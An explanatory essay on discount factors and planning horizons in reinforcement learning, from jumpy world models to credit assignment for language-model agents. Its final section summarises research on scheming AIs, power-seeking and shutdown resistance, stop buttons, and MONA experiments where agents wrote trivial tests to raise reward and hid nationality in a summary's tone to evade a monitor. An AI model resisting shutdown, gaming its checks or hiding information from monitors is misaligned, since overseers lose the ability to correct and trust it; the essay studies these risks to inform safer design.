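The model learns by bootstrapping, but with states in place of values. After the agent moves from s to s′, the training target for s is s′ with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state the model predicts from s′.

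An agent can also combine short jumps into a longer one. Suppose it has a model with γ = 0.9 and wants predictions for γ = 0.99. After each jump, it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise jumps again from the predicted state. Each step has a 0.1 chance of ending its jump, and each jump has a 0.1 chance of being the last, so each step has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of ending the sequence. This gives exactly the distribution for γ = 0.99. The agent makes an average of 10 jumps of 10 steps each, for an average distance of 100 steps.

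Instead of stopping at random, the agent can give the state after jump n a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. For a model with discount factor γ and a longer target γ′, the general formula is

αₙ = (1 − γ′)(γ′ − γ)ⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ)ⁿ

Covering 95% of the total weight at γ′ = 0.99 takes 29 jumps with this model, compared with 299 predictions from a one-step model.

Longer jumps reduce the errors that build up during planning, but increase those that build up during training, because the model bootstraps over a longer chain. Janner and colleagues concluded that an engineer can shift errors between training and planning but can't eliminate them. In their control experiments, the agent made a single jump with γ = 0.8 and used an ordinary value function with γ = 0.99 for everything beyond it:

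V(s) = 5 × (average reward after the jump) + 0.95 × (average value after the jump)

This agent learned about twice as fast as SAC on simulated control tasks. The weight of 0.95 shows that the agent still relied heavily on ordinary long-horizon values.

Early jump models became unreliable beyond 20 to 50 steps. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extended this range with flow matching, in which a network gradually turns random noise into a prediction. In a simple version, an older copy of the network produces a finished prediction, and the new network learns to reach it by a fresh path. In the improved version, the new network learns to match the older copy's direction at points along the older copy's path. This removes a source of noise that matters more as γ approaches 1.

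In a small maze task, the improved version's value errors stayed about the same as the horizon grew from 5 to 100 steps. At 100 steps, its squared error was nearly 10,000 times smaller than the simple version's. The average gain over four groups of tasks was only about tenfold, and for a simulated cheetah the error fell from 229 to 135. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes a further difficulty, which is that recorded runs are cut short and come from several policies, so they may not show where any one policy eventually leads.

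### Planning with jumps from different policies

Planning usually means considering several ways of behaving. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, 2026) trained one model to predict where each policy in a large set would lead over a range of horizons. Each policy is directed at a particular subgoal. The agent samples 256 or 1,024 sequences of subgoals, predicts a state for each stage, and starts following the first policy in the best sequence. It can replan as it goes.

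The weights keep the agent's objective at its full horizon even when the jumps are short. Suppose the agent discounts at γ = 0.995, a horizon of 200 steps, and considers following one policy for a jump with a horizon of 50 steps, then a second policy from then on. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two predicted states, the estimated value is 200 × (0.25r₁ + 0.75r₂). If the model is accurate, the average of this estimate over many samples equals the plan's value at γ = 0.995.

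With four cubes, this planner succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 9% for SHARSA. In a giant maze with a four-legged robot, it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56%. On long tasks, its average success rate was about three times that of a planner using a one-step model.

The results depended heavily on the policies available. With four cubes, four kinds of policy that almost never succeeded on their own succeeded 39% to 76% of the time with planning. But in the giant maze, three kinds that had failed on their own succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time with planning. A cube task breaks down into short moves that even a weak policy can often make, while a maze probably requires each policy to travel some distance reliably.

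Farebrother and colleagues also trained the model's long-horizon predictions to agree with its short-horizon ones. In the giant maze, this reduced the prediction error by up to 28%, and fewer predicted routes passed through walls. Planning success improved by only about 5% in relative terms. The planner's jumps had horizons of 50 to 100 steps, and at that range the predictions were already accurate enough to rank the plans.

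Jump models change how the agent computes a value without changing its objective. However, they limit which objectives it can use, because they predict which states the agent will reach, but not when it will reach them or which rewards it will collect on the way. That is enough to compute an expected discounted sum of rewards, but a risk-averse agent like the one in the previous section also needs to know how much its total reward might vary.

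### Joining two halves of a route

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, shortened the chain further for agents that learn from recorded data to reach any goal in as few steps as possible. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. If the environment isn't random, the best value of a goal d steps away is therefore γᵈ. Going through an intermediate state w can't be quicker than the shortest route, so

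V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w)V(w, g)

The two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route from s to g. With γ = 0.999, for example, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of 0.3677. Each 500-step half has a value of 0.6064, and 0.6064² = 0.3677.

Transitive RL chooses w only from states that the agent passed through between s and g in the same recorded run, because searching every possible w for the highest product would tend to select states whose values the neural network overestimates. It picks one of these recorded states at random and penalises estimates below the product more than estimates above it, which approximates taking the maximum.

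Splitting 1,000 steps exactly in half at each level takes about 10 levels, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For an agent that stores its values in a table, the paper proves that random splits give an average depth of at most log 1,000/log(4/3), or about 24 levels. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) splits each segment exactly in half and trains the short segments before the longer ones that depend on them.

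A short chain of updates can still produce large errors. Building a 1,000-step route from single steps takes 999 joins, no matter how few levels they are arranged in. If each join added 0.1 steps to the estimated distance, the total error would be about 100 steps, the same as with one-step updates and ten times as much as with ten-step backups. Halving helps when errors grow with distance. If each update overestimated the distance it was learning by 0.1%, the final estimate would be about 50% too high with one-step updates, 5% with ten-step backups and 1% with halving.

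The researchers tested Transitive RL on three of the tasks with a billion recorded steps. The table shows its average success rates alongside those of a Monte Carlo method that learns directly from the distances in the recorded runs.

| Task | One-step temporal-difference | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
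| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Transitive RL did about as well as multi-step backups with the best number of steps for each task, so its main practical advantage in these tests was that nobody had to search for that number. No method ever reached the hardest of the five goals in the 24-button puzzle. The experiments did not include the eight-cube task because methods without a hierarchy of policies had made no real progress on it.

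On ten standard benchmark tasks, many of them shorter, Transitive RL had the best average score but did clearly worse than another method on several. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 85% for contrastive RL. On a task with two cubes, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 64% for implicit Q-learning.

Randomness is a more basic problem. Suppose an agent tries to jump a ditch, succeeds one time in ten, and otherwise gets stuck forever. At γ = 0.999, the true value of reaching the other side is about 0.1. But in a recorded success the other side is one step away, so Transitive RL sets the value to 0.999. *GTRL* (2026), which combines this approach with temporal-difference learning, analyses the update as a search for the shortest path through a graph of one-step moves. That path can depend on a series of lucky moves. Joining halves changes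 only how the agent computes its values when outcomes are certain. In a random environment it can also change the objective, so the agent may prefer a short route that rarely works to a longer one that always does.

The method also works only for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. Multiplying the values of the two halves gives the right value for the whole because the only reward comes at the end. When the agent earns rewards along the way, it needs to know how much it collects in each half as well. Park and colleagues leave open whether their approach can extend to such tasks.

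## How far ahead does training make language-model agents look?

Language-model agents that fix software or search the web usually receive their only reward at the end of the task, like the goal-reaching agents in the previous section. Engineers mostly train them without a discount factor, so a good first step can receive as much credit as a good last one. This removes one limit on how far ahead an agent looks, but the training algorithm still has to identify which steps contributed to the reward.

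### One score for the whole attempt

The most common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent tries the same task several times, often eight, and an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

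GRPO needs no critic because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. But if all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. If some succeed, the failed attempts all get the same negative advantage, whether they completed most of the task or none of it. Within a successful attempt, a pointless search gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug.

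### Tokens, turns and trajectories

In *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to define an agent's action. An action can be a single token, a turn (one complete response, such as a tool call, after which the environment replies), or a trajectory (the whole attempt).

The meaning of a discount factor depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, which may not cover even one turn. If each turn is a step, the same γ gives a horizon of about 100 turns. GRPO treats the whole attempt as one action, so there is no delay between the action and its reward, and γ is effectively 1.

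With γ = 0.95 per turn, a turn that comes 10 turns before a success gets 60% of the credit it would get without discounting, and one that comes 40 turns before gets 13%. In a long task, an agent would therefore get very little credit for spending its first ten turns reading documentation.

### Discounting as a tax on length

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a discount in *ProCredit*, using AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out requests by operating simulated apps. ProCredit is a training method that gives credit to individual turns. After each turn, it reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete and records the fraction that pass. The turn's reward is half the change in that fraction, and completing the task adds a reward of 1 at the end.

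ProCredit gives each turn the sum of two advantages. One compares the attempt's total score with those of the other attempts at the task, as in GRPO. The other is the return from that turn onwards minus the average return over all turns in all the attempts.

One of the paper's examples is a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two other alarms. The table shows the returns for a successful attempt. The last column gives the returns from the same formula at γ = 0.95.

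| Turn | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Switch off the gym alarm | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| Switch off the work alarm | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Declare the task complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without discounting, reading the list gets as much credit as the change that follows it. With γ = 0.95, reading the list gets less credit, although the agent needs the list to know which alarms exist. Ma, Zhu and colleagues call this effect a length tax. With each extra turn, earlier turns get 5% less credit for later rewards, whether the extra turn was a waste or a necessary check.

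The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3.5, with three training runs for each setting. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the test set with familiar apps, along with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
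| 35 billion | 75.0 ± 0.6 | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

Removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13.5 points for the three models. The gain for the smallest model is close to the variation between runs, but the other two are larger. GiGPO is an older method that compares turns starting from similar states, and it normally uses γ = 0.95. Removing its discount made almost no difference for the smallest model but added 5.5 and 17.4 points for the other two.

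Discounting also shortened the attempts. The next table groups the tasks by how often GRPO solved them, and shows ProCredit's results first with γ = 0.95 and then with γ = 1.

| Model size | Difficulty | Average turns | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Easy | 15.5 / 18.4 | 92.6% / 93.3% |
| 4 billion | Medium | 20.2 / 23.9 | 69.0% / 73.8% |
| 4 billion | Hard | 29.3 / 33.7 | 17.9% / 20.2% |
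| 9 billion | Easy | 14.0 / 16.4 | 88.6% / 95.2% |
| 9 billion | Medium | 18.0 / 21.5 | 64.8% / 78.7% |
| 9 billion | Hard | 24.1 / 31.2 | 9.8% / 19.4% |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, discounting halved the success rate on hard tasks and lowered it by about 14 points on medium ones. On easy tasks it fell by 6.6 points, although Ma, Zhu and colleagues describe the easy-task results as almost unchanged.

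The pressure towards short attempts is easiest to see when every attempt in a group succeeds. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1 lowered the figure to between 5% and 16%. A random choice among eight attempts would pick the shortest 12.5% of the time, so undiscounted credit did not strongly favour short attempts.

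Discounting only in those groups, where the agent can already do the task, did not lower the smallest model's task completion rate, but it lowered the other two models' rates by more than 4 points compared with no discounting.

These results are good evidence against γ = 0.95 in attempts that can last 50 turns, but they don't show that every discount is harmful, because the paper compares only 0.95 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a turn would still get 67% of the credit for a success 40 turns later. ProCredit's comparison between attempts stays undiscounted even when γ = 0.95, so its two advantages are based on slightly different objectives, and that mismatch may cause some of the damage.

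### When a shorter attempt is better

Ma, Zhu and colleagues cite two earlier works as arguing that a discount is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. One, *GEM*, does describe such an incompatibility, but it treats this as a fault of GRPO and argues for being able to discount, because an agent with γ = 1 has no incentive to finish quickly. The other, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), itself defines the agent's goal as a discounted sum of rewards. ProCredit's own argument against discounting is stronger. Every attempt ends, so its total reward is finite without a discount, and the experiments show how much discounting worsens the results.

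Liu, Sims and colleagues tested the opposite case with a game in which the agent guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. They trained a small model with a method that works with any discount factor γ. It computes a separate return for each turn and standardises these returns across the batch. With smaller values of γ, the agent made fewer guesses and moved towards binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs at most six guesses.

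The two results are compatible. In the guessing game, the fastest strategy is also completely reliable, so the agent loses nothing by hurrying. In AppWorld, an agent that skips the extra turns for reading instructions or checking results may fail.

Discounting makes sense if it penalizes delay by the right amount. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and could spend five more turns checking its work. At γ = 0.95, those turns multiply the value of a success by 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate above 90%. That threshold may be reasonable if every turn is expensive or a user is waiting, but it is too high when failure is far worse than a few more minutes of computing. A designer who knows how large the penalty for a turn should be can also subtract it directly from the reward, which makes the penalty the same for each turn whether success is near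 or far.

Limiting the number of turns also encourages speed, and Liu, Sims and colleagues note that users of GRPO tune this limit to get efficient behaviour. The limit acts as a hard horizon, since a success that needs more turns earns no reward. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments on real software repositories, raising the limit from 10 to 40 tool calls increased success after training from 3% to 22%, although they also doubled the available tokens. In a simple text adventure with a four-step solution, most of the benefit came from raising the limit from six steps to eight. As with γ, a limit that suits one task can be much too short for another.

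### Why critics are returning

GRPO can use the result at the end of a long attempt, but it doesn't identify which turns mattered. A critic helps identify them by predicting the chance of success before and after each turn. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared the two approaches in text adventures. On a short task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 15% of the time before training, 18% after GRPO and 88% after PPO, which uses a critic. On a longer task, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 36% of the time after GRPO and 72% after PPO.

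Partial rewards can also help, depending on the task. In their software experiments, the agent reached a success rate of 22% when GRPO rewarded the fraction of tests passed, compared with 4.2% when it rewarded only complete success. The agent started at only 4%, so most of its groups probably contained no success to learn from. On AppWorld, Ma, Zhu and colleagues added final progress to GRPO's score, but the results didn't consistently improve. Knowing when the progress happened was more useful there, and ProCredit beat this version of GRPO at all three model sizes.

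Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether an ordinary PPO critic could correctly rank an agent's possible next actions partway through a task. They sampled several actions, ran the task to the end several times from each one, and compared the critic's ranking with the actual results. The rankings got worse with distance from the end of the task, and for the most distant decisions they were close to chance. A critic can therefore predict overall success reasonably well without being much use for choosing between two early actions.

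### Credit across turns, then across tokens

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a critic at two scales, after finding that its predictions changed mostly between turns. In a typical attempt by one search agent, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values.

Their method, MPO, first calculates how much the predicted chance of success changed over each turn. It then adds later changes, multiplying by λ = 0.8 for each turn of distance:

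Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁

Here δₜ is the change over turn t and Aₜ is the turn's credit. The table shows a worked example using an invented attempt that succeeds after three turns.

| Turn | Chance of success before | Chance after | Change | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.70 |

Turn 2 was a mistake by the critic's estimates, but it still gets positive credit because the attempt then succeeded. A high λ gives more weight to what actually happened, while λ = 0 relies entirely on the critic's predictions.

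MPO then adjusts the credit of individual tokens. It makes a similar calculation within the turn, using λ = 0.95 per token, and subtracts the turn's average, so the tokens' average credit stays equal to the turn's credit.

λ and γ both give less weight to distant steps, but they have different effects. MPO uses γ = 1, so its critic predicts the full chance of success however far away the end is. A discount of 0.95 would reduce that prediction for distant successes even if the critic were perfect. With a perfect, undiscounted critic, λ has no such effect, because later changes in the prediction average out to zero. Liu, Kai and colleagues prove this for their own version of the calculation, showing that the expected credit ranks actions by their true chance of success at any λ. If the critic is imperfect, λ controls how much of the critic's error enters the credit.

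On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with MPO answered 48.1% correctly on one attempt, compared with 39.3% for GRPO, 40.9% for PPO and 43.8% for the best competing method. MPO also scored highest on all the other benchmarks and at a larger model size, although some leads were tiny, such as 0.12 points on one test.

Removing the adjustment between tokens reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score to 41.8%. Changing λ between turns to 0.6 or 0.85 reduced the score by only 0.6 and 1.7 points, respectively. Ren and colleagues ran each of these settings once and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

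*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also divides credit between turns and then between tokens, but finds that the turns matter more. Its method, FACTOR, uses the changes in the table directly, with λ = 0 and γ = 1. The changes add up to 0.6, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.4, so splitting the credit doesn't change its total. FACTOR then uses a copy of the model, given the environment's response, to shift credit between the tokens of an action.

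FACTOR also corrects a less obvious effect of action length. If training averages over all tokens in a batch, a six-token action has twice the influence of a three-token action with the same credit. FACTOR averages over the tokens within each action first, so the two actions have equal influence.

FACTOR beat the method it builds on by 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points on three benchmarks, with the largest gain on the benchmark with the longest tasks. Replacing the separate credit for each action with one score per attempt lowered its results by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points. Removing the division of credit between tokens made almost no difference on one benchmark and reduced results by 1.6 and 2.1 points on the others. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment because it runs extra continuations to train its critic.

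The evidence for assigning credit to turns is therefore more consistent than the evidence for assigning it to tokens. Ma, Zhu and colleagues also spread each turn's progress reward evenly over its tokens. Completion fell by 8.3 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the middle one, and barely changed for the largest. But an even spread contains no information about which tokens mattered, so this test doesn't rule out the more selective methods.

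### Spending extra attempts where the critic is weakest

One can check a critic directly by returning to a point partway through an attempt, letting the agent continue from there several times, and counting the successes. This takes a lot of computation in long tasks, so *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) chooses the points where another continuation should reduce the critic's error the most.

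FOCUS trains agents on tasks too long for the model's context window. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary and continues from it, a step called compaction. FOCUS assigns credit to each segment between one summary and the next, which usually covers several turns. Each summary is also a convenient place to restart.

Suppose the critic predicts a 0.8 chance of success at one of these points, but only one of three continuations succeeds. FOCUS counts the critic's prediction as one extra observation, so the new estimate is (0.8 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45. If the estimate at the next summary is 0.6, the segment between the two points gets a credit of 0.15. The results of the continuations also train the critic to improve its predictions on later tasks. The experiments use γ = 1.

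With the same budget for generating text, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with FOCUS answered 55.4% of held-out BrowseComp-Plus questions, compared with 48.2% for GRPO. Ren and colleagues used different models and test conditions, so their scores can't be compared with these. On a legal-reasoning benchmark, FOCUS scored 56.5% and GRPO 52.4%. Choosing the restart points at random gave 52.7%, which suggests that extra continuations help little unless they start in the right places. A 27-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points on the legal tasks, and the 90% confidence interval, from −1.2 to 5.3, includes zero.

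The same experiments show that γ = 1 doesn't guarantee patient behaviour. Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls on all three benchmarks. They increasingly submitted an answer straight after a summary, even when they still had documents to read. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues suspect that giving one score to the whole attempt makes this habit easy to reinforce. If a hasty answer happens to be right, every token in the attempt gets positive credit, including those in which the agent decided to stop reading. Poor credit assignment may therefore make an agent stop early even without discounting.

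### Has anyone used several discount factors?

Credit can be assigned to tokens, turns, segments or whole trajectories, and this choice determines which part of an attempt a reward reinforces. The multi-timescale values in earlier sections instead use different discount factors, which determine how much a reward counts at a given delay. Despite its name, MPO assigns credit at several scales but uses only one discount factor.

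The critic in SCALE, a method by Liu, Kai and colleagues, comes closer. One head predicts the discounted return and the other predicts the undiscounted chance that the agent will eventually complete the task. SCALE adds the advantages from the two heads, giving the success head less weight when its predictions are poor relative to a constant guess at the average success rate. This comparison avoids the problem Sun had on LunarLander with weights based on raw error.

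The table shows average success rates for an 8-billion model on AppWorld and on BFCL-v4, a test of tool use.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.8% | 49.1% |
| Success head present, but no credit from it | 46.3% | 44.0% |
| No success head | 43.3% | 39.9% |
| No return head | 29.8% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.3% | 26.7% |

Adding the success head as an extra prediction helped by 3 to 4 points, and using it for credit assignment added about 5 more. These gains correspond to the two possible benefits of multi-timescale values, better learning and a different training signal. Without the success head, the method should be very close to ordinary PPO, but it scored 7 and 13 points higher, so some other difference between the two must matter as well. The heads also predict different things, since only the return can include partial rewards, so the comparison doesn't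 isolate the effect of γ.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, a method that works without a critic. GACA combines the undiscounted score of the whole attempt with a discounted return for each step, and gives the discounted return more weight when the model assigned an unusually low probability to the agent's response. On household tasks in a text environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 96.9% of the time with these changing weights. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, the undiscounted score alone 85.9%, and the discounted return alone 84.6%. Shuffling the weights between steps reduced success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which weights. Each figure comes from one trained model, and the two signals differ in how they compare attempts as well as in discounting.

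None of these methods trains a language-model agent on a set of values that differ only in γ, so they don't show whether multi-timescale values would help. One could test this directly by applying Sun's target decoupling to such an agent, with the undiscounted head training the policy, and comparing it with an agent whose critic has the same number of heads, all at γ = 1.

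## Does the choice of timescale make an agent easier to control?

Training a language-model agent without a discount lets it learn from results that come many turns later. It might also teach the agent long plans that people can't follow. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed short horizons to make agents easier to predict, limit, correct or stop.

Whether a short horizon makes an agent easier to control depends on which horizon is short. The training discount sets how much credit an action gets for a later reward. The episode length limits how late a reward can come and still affect training. The goal horizon is how far ahead the trained agent's goals reach. Designers choose the first two, but the goal horizon results from training, and they have no reliable way to measure it.

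*Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, gives the example of an agent that learns to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. Suppose the agent takes one step per second and trains with γ = 0.99. Its effective horizon is 100 seconds, and a coin at the end of the ten minutes has 0.2% of the weight of a coin now. A coin in the eleventh minute has no effect on training. Even so, the trained agent might aim to collect coins either for ten minutes or forever.

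An agent that acts on its Q-values uses the training discount, γ, in every choice, so its goal horizon is probably close to its effective horizon. In a language-model agent, γ affects only how training changes the network's weights. The trained network doesn't use γ to choose actions, and it could pursue goals over any period it can represent.

### Why short training need not produce short goals

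An agent whose goal is to collect coins for ten minutes and one whose goal is to collect them forever would behave almost identically in a ten-minute episode. Training can't easily select between the two goals, so which one the agent learns may depend on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. Training may not remove the longer-term goal even if it slightly reduces reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion. The comparison shows that training on short episodes could produce long-term goals, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

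A designer can also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes what designers call an episode from the period over which training actually penalises an agent for ignoring consequences. As an example of how the two can differ, he describes an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designer treats each day as a separate episode. The table shows the agent's reward today.

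| | Takes the 1 today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Took the 1 yesterday | 1 | 0 |
| Gave yesterday | 11 | 10 |

Taking the 1 earns more today, whatever happened yesterday. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents on a problem of this kind in 2020. According to Carlsmith, agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the 1, but with some settings Q-learning agents gave almost 90% of the time, even though their algorithm ignored the next day's reward. This is probably because Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action, without separating the effect of today's choice from the effect of yesterday's. An agent that has given for many days in a row therefore associates giving with 10, while one that has repeatedly taken the 1 associates taking with 1.

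Carlsmith thinks agents are more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode if they are trained on longer episodes, or on short episodes that designers deliberately aim at long-term results. A short episode is therefore some evidence that an agent's goals are short-term, but no guarantee.

### What farsighted optimal agents tend to do

A long goal horizon worries safety researchers because staying switched on helps with almost any distant goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this argument a mathematical form. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

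POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V\* is the value of the best policy for that function, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining discounted sum into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow just because γ does.

In the paper's example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is that state's average reward, 1/2. From a second state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. It picks the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every γ.

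A third state also has a neighbour, but the neighbour sends the agent straight back. Call the state's own reward a and the neighbour's reward b. If b is larger, the agent can collect it only on every other step, and has to accept a in between. Its best rewards from the next step on therefore alternate between the larger of a and b, which averages 2/3, and a, which averages 1/2:

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

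| γ | Switched off | Neighbour sends the agent back | Agent can stay at the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

At γ = 0 only the next step counts, and both of the states with neighbours offer a choice of two rewards on that step. As γ rises, it matters more that the agent can't stay permanently in one of the neighbours, and POWER in the state next to it falls from 2/3 to 7/12. A longer horizon favours states whose options last, so it doesn't make every state more powerful.

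Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that maximise average reward, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Here "tend to" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions make it optimal to end up somewhere else as make it optimal to end up switched off.

A small calculation shows how discounting changes this tendency. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off. If it stops them, it enters a hallway for one step and then settles permanently in one of nine rooms. The off state, the hallway and the rooms all have random rewards between 0 and 1. The best of nine rooms averages 0.9 and the hallway averages 0.5, so resisting is worth 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ per step on average. Because the off state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions for which shutdown is best is

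1 − 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.9γ = 0.5 − 0.4γ

The chance that the agent accepts shutdown is 10% at γ = 1, 14% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0. Shortening the horizon removes the general tendency to resist, but even at γ = 0 the agent resists whenever the hallway gives more reward than being off.

The shutdown theorem applies only to average reward, and the results that hold at every γ need exact symmetries in the environment. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. All the theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe, which trained networks rarely do. They also give equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, although designers choose rewards deliberately.

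Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that aren't optimal. Turner infers that a very intelligent agent would probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. This argument rests on the mathematics of possible goals, and is only weak evidence about which goals training produces.

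### A planner that stops after N steps

If distant goals give an agent reasons to resist control, one remedy is to build a planner that can't consider them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that runs indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. It would never develop a new capability whose benefits take more than N steps to arrive, so people would have fewer long-term plans to look for. Mistakes in how its reward function treats the distant future would have no immediate effect on safety. In an outright conflict, people could also exploit its shortsightedness.

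Holtman argues for these benefits but doesn't test them. The argument is most convincing when the planner is an explicit part of the program, because the designer then sets the goal horizon directly. Such an agent also weights rewards equally over the next N steps and ignores later ones. In an earlier section, this kind of weighting led an agent to postpone a reward forever, so the agent can behave oddly even when its reward function is right.

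The same paper proposes a stop button that works without a short horizon. The agent plans using a model of the world in which the button has no effect, so it gains nothing directly by preventing people from pressing the button. Holtman points out that the agent may still have indirect reasons to do so. For example, an agent that planned to threaten people might first block access to the button to make its threats work better.

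### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

A very short horizon usually makes an agent less useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this by having an overseer judge the long-term worth of each step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training rewards a step for everything that follows it, while MONA rewards it only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

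The overseer's approval is a prediction of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the outcome. In effect, the agent trains with γ = 0, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. The table uses invented scores to show why this matters.

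| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct but trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they raise the later reward for code. MONA uses only the reward for the tests, which is the same in both rows, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial ones. In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. It earned more of the training reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on thorough held-out tests.

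In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then approve or reject it from the summary alone. Cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so the model could earn more reward by leaking nationality into the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to hide the information in its tone, for example describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality changed the ordinary agent's decisions but not the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

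The monitor apparently did little to cause the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in tone. They suggest the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

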